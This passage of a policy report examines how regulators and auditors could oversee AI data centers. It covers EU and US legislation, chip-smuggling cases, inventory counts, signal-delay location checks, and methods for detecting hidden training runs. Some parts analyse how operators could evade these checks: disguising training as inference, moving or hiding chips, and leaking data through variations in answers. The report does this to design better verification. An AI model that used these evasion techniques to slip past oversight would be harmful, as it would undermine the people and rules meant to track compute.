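A provider could declare for itself that it met level 1. For levels 2 to 4, it would have to hire an independent auditor and submit the audit for review every year. The auditor could not have sold related consulting services to the provider in the previous 12 months, or have audited it under the act in the previous ten years. But the same auditor could do the annual review, so a provider could apparently keep one firm for a long time.

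The procedure for recognizing services is designed to work across borders:

1. The provider applies to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment.
2. The authority has 60 days to assess the audit and evidence, not counting time spent waiting for more information.
3. If the authority intends to approve the service, the other countries have 60 days to object.
4. If nobody objects, the approval applies throughout the EU. The Commission can settle a dispute with a binding decision.

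The right to object would make certification shopping harder if the other countries had enough staff to read the evidence. Authorities could also inspect business premises when they suspected a violation. Each country would set its own penalties, so an operator could still face very different fines for the same fault.

Under the proposal, the Commission could allow companies from a particular foreign country to seek level 3, one of the higher levels, if that country had no power to make them disrupt services, among other conditions. The US would probably struggle to qualify, since American providers must obey US sanctions.

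Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. Peters (2026) presents the trade association CCIA's objections in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* finds that global providers could still take part but would face more requirements.

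The effect on the market depends largely on how many services governments assign to levels 3 and 4. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. If it is right, American companies could keep most of their public-sector business, and the market might change less than CCIA fears.

The act would also require any EU country where companies are building data centers to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Authorities there would have 12 months to decide on a complete permit application. Sustainability requirements in the zones would have to use common EU indicators, but countries could set different limits.

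These changes would affect the example campus less than the act's name suggests. A site used only to train a private developer's models would not need an assurance level. The Commission would monitor the EU's total computing capacity to identify shortages, but no article would require anyone to report what the chips were used for.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act was still before Parliament and the Council on November 18, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technology and help European companies grow. It would not apply to most operators until at least a year after adoption.

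### Which differences do harm?

Many differences are sensible responses to local conditions. Germany can require data centers to supply heat to nearby homes, but tropical Malaysia would have little demand for it. A dry region has good reason to set stricter water limits than a wet one, even if this means using more electricity for cooling.

Different reporting deadlines are a nuisance but rarely dangerous, because a company can prepare one set of facts and send it first to the country with the shortest deadline. The burden is greatest in the first hours of an incident, when the people who understand the attack may have to fill in several forms instead of stopping it.

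Duplicated audits waste more time, but auditors can share some of the work. The sample of 25 badge changes from the campus's SOC 2 audit could also support a C5 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But if the operator left a change off the list used for sampling, all three auditors would miss it.

The gaps in coverage are more serious. NIS2 may not cover a German campus used only by the developer that owns it, and US export rules do not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. More mutual recognition would not help in either case, because there may be no audit to recognize.

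### Do operators move to avoid oversight?

Training an AI model is easier to move than most computing. A chatbot works better if its servers are fairly close to its users, but a training run can take place anywhere with enough chips and power. A developer could therefore choose a country for training partly because of its rules.

Some companies have moved work abroad because of legal restrictions. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips there. They went to use chips that US rules kept out of China, which is different from looking for a country with fewer inspections.

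Singapore is another partial example. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and allowed only a small number when it resumed in 2022. Companies then built heavily in Johor, the neighboring part of Malaysia. The near-total ban evidently pushed investment there, but an annual audit would cost an operator far less.

Taxes also influence where operators build. Virginia's legislative research agency estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by data center companies receiving the state's tax exemption would not have come without it. An operator that chose Virginia for the exemption would also be in a place with no federal security inspections, and nobody could tell from its choice whether the lack of inspections mattered.

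The US has many AI data centers and few rules for them, but the presence of leading developers, plentiful capital and large energy supplies could also explain why operators build there. The evidence that operators choose sites specifically for lighter oversight is therefore thin. It would be more convincing if similar projects moved elsewhere after a country introduced inspections while taxes and access to power stayed the same.

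Whether a developer can avoid a law by moving depends on what triggers the law. A developer that moved its training from Germany to Texas would escape German rules on buildings, but it would still have to comply with the EU AI Act if it sold the model in the EU. If it kept the model for its own use outside the EU, the Act would probably not apply.

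## Can an auditor confirm that every chip and site has been declared?

Any check on what a data center computes starts from the number of chips it has. Suppose the operator of the example campus declared only 90,000 of its 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, the other 10,000 could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days, and an auditor who examined every job on the declared chips would miss all of that computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two tasks: accounting for the data centers that inspectors know about, and ruling out hidden ones.

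### An inventory audit

The auditor first asks the chip and server makers which serial numbers they shipped to the campus, then compares their answers with the operator's invoices, customs declarations and delivery notes.

Suppliers can be deceived, though. The Wire China describes a US court case involving a company called Hao Global, which bought 60 circuit boards, each designed for up to eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Lenovo's compliance team heard that the chips were for a user in the US, but the actual buyer was in Shenzhen.

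Next, the auditor works out how many chips the campus should have:

expected chips = chips at the last count + deliveries − chips scrapped − chips sold or moved

The subtractions need the most attention, because an operator can easily sell a working chip that it has written off as broken. For each scrapped chip in the sample, the auditor looks for its serial number on the manufacturer's return receipt or a recycler's destruction certificate. For each resold chip, the auditor asks the buyer to confirm the purchase.

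The auditor then walks through the halls to count the chips. The operator should stop moving chips until the count is over. If it has several sites, they should all be counted on the same day, because otherwise it could truck the same servers from one site to the next. A chip's serial number is often hidden under a cooling plate, so reading it by eye means shutting down the server and opening it. Software can collect all 100,000 numbers much faster, but it relies on the management plane, which the operator controls. The auditor should therefore collect the full list electronically and open a sample of servers to check it.

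Auditors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling from the list of declared ones, so they also have to pick racks, storerooms and crates at random and check that every chip in them is on the list.

A chip count starts to go out of date when the auditor leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors install cameras after counting, to make sure declared chips stay in the building. Tamper-evident seals can serve a similar purpose, but sealing every server would be impractical on a campus where hardware fails about 48 times a day. It would be easier to seal the emergency exits and spare loading docks, and film the one route by which chips are allowed to leave.

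### How many chips to check

The sampling formula for badge changes also works for chips. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance requires checking about 3,000.

| Missing chips | Share of the campus | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time the missing chips would need for 10^25 FLOP |
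|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | About 60 | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 | 116 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 | 32 years |

The last column assumes 40% utilization. A regulator worried about secret training runs could be fairly comfortable with 300 checks, because a theft small enough to escape them would not supply enough chips for a large run from this one campus. An export official would want more checks, because a smuggler could take 100 H100s from each of many sites, and 100 H100s cost at least $2.25 million at the price Hao Global paid.

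These figures assume that the auditor picks chips one at a time. Checking 3,000 chips by opening 375 servers, each with eight chips, is less likely to reveal that whole servers are missing. If the operator sold 13 complete servers, or 104 chips, a sample of 375 servers would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. As a simple remedy, the auditor can count all 12,500 servers, which requires no tools, and open a sample to confirm that they are not empty boxes.

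### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out AI chips and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. From its launch in 2023 to late 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records described in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. More than half of the hardware came from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US does not allow in China. But when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs.

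If both figures are right, tens of thousands of chips were not where Nvidia looked. They could have gone to China, but they could also have been at other sites or in storage. Senator Cotton's office wrote in October 2025 that officials had found export-controlled chips still in boxes. However, most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before the figures came out, which is a long time to leave such expensive equipment unused.

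The public evidence that they did go to China is weaker. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) quotes an unnamed Indonesian official who said that police, acting on an FBI request, had found apparently unused server racks and no GPUs. Investigators believed that much of the hardware had continued to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Its data centers also appear to have served customers in China remotely. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* notes that this is not necessarily illegal.

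Some restricted chips reached China, but the public evidence does not show that they passed through Megaspeed. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was first shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped to Malaysia* (2026)). An investigator who recovers a server can use the maker's records to find where it was first shipped, but not who moved it from there.

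In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

The company at the center of the case has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). If the auditor gets the serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, it could compare them with the inventory to establish how many chips are missing, though not where they went. This comparison would have been more useful in 2024 or 2025, when suppliers could still have stopped shipping.

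### Location checks by signal delay

US officials have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can't show where the chips are once someone has unpacked them. A location check that runs on the chip itself would let officials keep checking where it is after that.

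A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose the example campus is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a trusted server in Singapore. If the server gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal traveled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. Even at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometers. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

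A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), this makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though it is less precise.

A slow reply proves little, because the cause may be distance or a congested network. A fast reply shows which region the chip is in but not which building, since moving it 10 kilometers changes the round trip by only about a tenth of a millisecond. If a chip does not reply at all, it may be broken, switched off or held by a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the secret key the main security problem, because anyone who has the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

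A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a much weaker reason not to use it to catch smuggling.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal delay with GPS, network mapping, inventory software, and in-person, mail and video inspections. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only signal delay and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious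 results, and acknowledge that signal delay has serious limitations.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

A revised version of the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips in foreign countries. Signal-delay checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would both qualify. Rehman (2026), who quotes the revised version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators who know when an inspector is coming can move incriminating equipment first. Advance notice would most help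 operators hiding undeclared chips. It would be less useful to an operator with missing chips, because borrowed replacements would have the wrong serial numbers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

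On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote on it that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the package. None of the three was law on December 9. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad, so it would not require location checks on a campus in Texas.

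### Looking for undeclared sites

Even a correct count of every chip on the campus won't reveal an undeclared building elsewhere. A site the size of the example campus is hard to hide, though. It uses as much electricity as about 150,000 American homes, and satellite images can show its large substation, rows of cooling equipment and, usually, backup generators. Thermal images can also show the heat that almost all of its 180 megawatts becomes. The US government's Landsat satellites have thermal pixels 100 meters wide, which is fine enough to pick out a hot campus but not to tell an AI data center from another heavy user of electricity.

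Building permits and applications for grid connections often give the owner's name and the planned capacity. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records, but it still needs fuel deliveries or a gas pipeline. Suppliers of chips, transformers and chillers also know where their largest orders went.

Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements in its public database of large AI data centers. At the database's launch in November 2025, Epoch estimated that it covered about 15% of the AI computing power chip companies had delivered worldwide. The database is useful for following known projects, but a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site does not exist.

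Few operators publish chip counts that would allow a direct test of such estimates, and the errors could be large. Suppose an outsider correctly estimates the example campus's total power at 180 megawatts, but knows only that the PUE is between 1.1 and 1.4 and that the computing equipment draws 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip. The campus could then have from 64,000 to 164,000 chips. If a supplier confirmed the chip model, and therefore the figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the range would narrow to between 86,000 and 109,000.

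Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger evidence from whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and they could expose a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above, because a construction worker or technician may know what it is. How well these programs work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about an undeclared site and how loyal they are to those hiding it.

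The number of chips in undeclared sites is also uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the chips were all H100s, they would have about 1.8 times the computing power of the example campus. Researchers extrapolate from known cases, and Feldgoise says they do not know whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. If investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if 50% were hidden and 500,000 if 90% were.

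### Training spread over many sites

Spreading training over many small sites makes undeclared computing harder to find, because each site uses less power and looks more like an ordinary building. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium-sized site that could contribute to a large run, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. With the example chips, such a site would draw about 9 megawatts, a twentieth of the campus's power. Because the 5,000 figure is only an illustration, it does not establish how small a site inspectors could safely ignore.

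This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Spreading chips out does much less harm to an inventory audit if the sites are declared. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of detecting a 1% shortfall whether 100,000 chips are on one campus or at 20 sites, although auditors have to travel more to cover 20 sites.

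## Can an auditor verify what the chips were used for?

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the example campus holds exactly the 100,000 chips its operator declared. Over 100 days, those chips provide 240 million chip-hours and perform 8.64×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP would use 1.16% of that compute, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the auditor has to account for about 98.8% of the chips' time.

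Baker and colleagues divide verification into two checks: whether the declared jobs happened as described, and whether the chips did anything else. They propose six layers that could eventually do both. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

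If the auditor could pick any chip-hour and learn for certain what the chip had been doing, only about 260 random picks would be needed for a 95% chance of finding the hidden run. The hard part is finding out what a chip was doing without relying on the operator's word or exposing the developer's secrets.

### Recognizing training from existing records

Software can learn to recognize AI training from the power, bandwidth and billing records that cloud providers hold. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, and rates the method as ready for use where customers cooperate. The provider doesn't have to look at anyone's code, data or weights, but it learns only that a job looks like training, not which model the customer is training or why.

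Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including temperature, memory use and power draw, from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise AI training and then improved the classifier to catch them. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest ones.

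Even the 98.2% detection rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured is less impressive when the hidden run is a small part of the total. Suppose the campus declares only inference, and the auditor classifies 10,000 randomly chosen readings. About 116 would come from the hidden run, and the classifier would flag 114 of them. At the measured false-alarm rate of about 3%, it would also flag about 300 inference readings. The auditor could still notice about 110 more alarms than a campus running only inference would produce, but only if they knew the false-alarm rate for this campus's own jobs very accurately.

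The readings also have to be genuine. A provider monitoring a tenant controls the software that collects the readings, but an operator under audit could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent this.

### Measuring power from outside

An auditor can own and seal a sensor on a power cable, which removes the need to trust the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the signal from a GPU's power supply. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the classifier was 97% accurate on model families it was not trained on. One disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88% until the researchers added a second test.

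Kimpson recorded an Nvidia H200 doing its declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching software to recognize training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need a rule for ignoring brief alarms on single chips.

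The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the auditor leaves out a kind of work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training, but this does not expose every corrupted recording. The results may not carry over to a cluster, since the tested model had only 168 million weights and ran on one chip.

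A meter on the whole site's supply would be simpler to install. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. Taking at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In small tests, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. Over a day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

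These figures apply to a training run that dominates the site. In the simulation, one job used 90% of the power, and four small training runs using 1.25% each were treated as background. The hidden run on the example campus would use 1.16% of the chips, so this meter would probably miss it. The meter would be more useful for checking that a site declared for inference had not switched to training. The auditor would still have to investigate each alarm, because other repetitive work can produce the same rhythm.

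### Re-running parts of a declared job

An auditor can check that a declared training run took place by repeating parts of it. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and records the code, settings and training data. The auditor later picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the recorded steps from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and compares the result with the later one.

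Checking what the chips were used for requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose doing it on a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides guard. The auditor supplies and runs the machines so the developer can't rig them. The developer controls what data leaves the cluster and lets out only a short result, such as pass or fail, so the auditor can't take the model's weights.

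The computing time an audit needs depends heavily on the length of each piece. An hour of training on the whole campus takes 100,000 chip-hours to repeat, or just over four days on a trusted cluster with 1,000 of the same chips. With hourly checkpoints, a 100-day run has 2,400 pieces. If the developer had falsified 1% of them, the auditor would have to repeat about 280 for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take the trusted cluster more than three years. With a checkpoint every minute, the auditor would have to repeat about 300 pieces, but could finish in three weeks.

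A match shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but a dishonest developer might have constructed the records afterward to fit. Researchers have proposed ways to make this harder, such as requiring the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, and checking whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the data the model supposedly saw last. Baker and colleagues consider these defenses powerful but note that few experiments have tested them, and someone could invent a new kind of forgery. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now a common way to train.

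Re-running only tests what the developer declared. A developer could pass every test on one model while training another on the remaining chips.

### Why honest results may not match

Two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the answer to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

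A GPU splits long sums among many small processors and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. A different chip model or software version can also change the order. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can build up.

The auditor can either remove this variation or allow for it. Baker and colleagues think exact matches are feasible for inference if the developer records the software's random choices, keeps the same requests grouped together, and uses whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition normally makes no difference. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, but GPUs often run faster when the order of addition can vary.

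Alternatively, the auditor can accept small differences. In some training experiments, false declarations caused much larger differences than random variation did. But the auditor must choose how much difference to allow, and loosening the limit so that honest developers don't fail also makes false declarations harder to detect.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A device on every outside connection would calculate a hash of each block of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes and cannot be used to recover the data.

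The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator must keep the original data. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the matching records to a secure facility, which re-runs the job and checks whether the output produces the same hash. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 hashes would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a fiber, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor, and each side can check the other's components. The device also overwrites unused parts of data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, which limits the operator's ability to signal through them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

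Nobody has built the device, so its costs are estimates. If 100,000 GPUs each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the operator would store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would account for less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. They deliberately chose a wasteful case in which every token travels in its own 200-byte package, and they think better data management could cut storage by several orders of magnitude.

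The fingerprints could also leak some information. If each hash covered a single token, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and read the answers by matching the results. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package, or covering more data with each hash.

The system would make it hard to secretly export the results of a hidden job, but an operator could still train an undeclared model and keep it inside. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider taps on the network between the chips. On the example campus, that network can carry 5 petabytes a second, so even a random sample of one millionth of the traffic would produce 432 terabytes a day. Researchers have not yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

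### Attestation and secure processors

The chips could also provide evidence through hardware attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can use the statement to confirm that the chip is genuine and running approved software, but not to determine what the software is being used for.

Baker and colleagues would extend this with "workload certificates". Approved system software would check which code, data and weights a job used, and the chip would sign the result. To stop the operator from deleting certificates, the chip would keep a protected count of how many it had issued. Another feature, confidential computing, hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. An auditor could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security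 Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

This approach could eventually produce the smallest errors, because the auditor would not have to infer from outside what a chip was doing. But it depends on the chips being secure. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies, and manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already shipped. Replacing 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume. Ansari adds, citing an earlier report, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. The earlier report noted that Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation.

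Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would move the checking to a separate processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out of the chip. It could count operations, record which data a developer used, and show that certain work did not take place. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys. Because the processor does only this job, designers can put security ahead of speed and publish the design for others to inspect. But nobody has established how much the monitoring would slow the AI chip, and Ansari reports that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

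Some versions could also block a job or shut the chip down if it lacked a valid license. This would give the license issuer control over the chip's use, which many governments would resist if the issuer were another country. An auditor does not need that control to learn what a chip has done.

### Checks on inference

Inference is easier to sample than training because it consists of many short, separate jobs. The auditor picks an answer at random, reruns the job on the trusted cluster with the same model, input text and random choices, and compares the results. If the operator had used a smaller model and used the freed computing power for something else, the answer would probably differ. The auditor can make cheating harder by also comparing intermediate values inside the model.

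Running a model with 405 billion weights takes about 8.1×10^11 FLOP per token. To disguise 10^25 FLOP of hidden training as inference, an operator would have to invent about 12 trillion tokens of answers. If the campus declared only inference, a random sample of about 260 tokens from its records would have a 95% chance of including an invented one. The operator might instead copy old answers and claim to have calculated them again, so the auditor should also look for duplicates.

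Exact matches are becoming more practical. Cankaya and colleagues report that much inference software already gives identical results when run on the same hardware with the same settings. They also report that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results for a leading model with little apparent loss of speed.

Unless replayed answers must match the originals exactly, an operator can hide information in small variations between answers. Cankaya and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with 30 billion weights in which replay checks reduced the hidden information to about 0.1 bits per token, from a theoretical maximum of about 17. At that rate, if the example campus generated 2,000 tokens per chip per second, it could still leak 20 megabits a second, enough to export the model with 405 billion weights in under four days. A site that only trains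 models produces far less text and would leak much less this way.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing requests for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. To reduce the risk to users' privacy, they suggest deleting records after a few days, letting large customers keep their own, or storing only a random sample. The auditor would choose the sample by looking only at the records' hashes.

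### Compute accounting on the example campus

In compute accounting, the auditor estimates everything the campus did, subtracts the declared jobs that passed their checks, and asks whether enough is left for a hidden run. Suppose the developer declares a single training run of 8.64×10^26 FLOP, and re-running pieces of it supports the claim. The auditor then calculates how much chip time it explains:

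chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

Each chip can perform 9×10^18 FLOP an hour at its peak. At 40% utilization, the declared run would use all 240 million chip-hours. But if the chips actually achieved 42%, it used only 228.6 million, which left 11.4 million for other work. The hidden run needs only a quarter of that remainder.

| Utilization actually achieved | Chip time left over | FLOP the campus could perform in that time |
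|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | None |
| 40.5% | 1.2% | 1.08×10^25 |
| 41% | 2.4% | 2.16×10^25 |
| 45% | 11.1% | 1.08×10^26 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.16×10^26 |

To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP this way, the auditor would have to know the utilization to within half a percentage point, which is probably unrealistic. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day changed the training speed by 1% to 2%. On the example campus, a 1.2% difference in speed accounts for as much compute as the hidden run.

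An auditor who assumes high utilization as a precaution will create trouble for honest developers. If the auditor assumes 42% and the developer achieved 40%, the developer will have 11.4 million chip-hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed utilization, which would also lower their electricity bills. But a developer might not want an auditor's advice on how to run its training software.

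The auditor could instead estimate the total number of operations from power readings, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chip uses its memory. A 1.2% error in the estimate would again be as large as the hidden run.

Repeated calculations make this estimate much less certain. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Training takes six FLOP per weight and token, two of which come from running the model on the text. A developer that repeats all of that part uses eight. If the sensors show 8.64×10^26 operations, this developer would declare 6.48×10^26 of useful work and attribute the other 2.16×10^26 to repeats. If it had not repeated anything, it could have used those operations for a hidden run more than 20 times the size the auditor is looking for.

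A rule could limit or forbid repeats, though Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient. The auditor could also time the declared code with and without repeats on a trusted cluster. Inference normally involves no repeats, so this problem mainly affects training.

A third approach is to compare each chip's power pattern with its declared work, as Kimpson did on one GPU. The auditor would not have to estimate the campus's total operations, but would need sensors throughout the campus and confidence that a hidden job could not imitate a declared one.

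The methods can strengthen one another. If a developer had to disguise a run and needed as much extra computation as Kimpson and colleagues found, 10^25 FLOP of useful training would take 1.9 to 3.7×10^25 FLOP. The hidden run would occupy 2.2% to 4.2% of the chips' time instead of 1.16%. But a developer could spread an undisguised run over a year and use only 0.3% of the chips' time.

A higher threshold makes the problem much easier. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the auditor has to account for 88.4% of the chips' time and know their utilization to within 4.6 percentage points. A careful auditor might manage that with measurements from similar runs, as long as repeated calculations were under control.

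### How ready are these methods?

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | What the auditor or a trusted machine sees | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying jobs from provider data | The provider and its readings | Size, timing and power use of jobs | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Outside power sensors | The sensor and any reference recording | Timing and pattern of power use | Usable now for rough detection |
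| Re-running | The trusted cluster | Code, data and weights, inside the cluster | Needs research and development |
| Traffic fingerprints | The auditor's own components and the physical isolation of the site | Hashes, plus full records of sampled jobs inside a secure facility | Not rated |
| Attestation of what a job did | The chip's manufacturer | Signed records of jobs | Needs research and development |
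| FlexHEGs | The added processor and its enclosure | All instructions and data, inside the enclosure | Needs research and development |

Ansari's main finding is that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware for this purpose, and that it would take another four years for the hardware to be widely used. If the companies had started in April 2026, the chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

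Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to complete either of their two checks. Their view is compatible with Ansari's more favorable rating, since a regulator could start using classification immediately and still learn little about what a developer was training.

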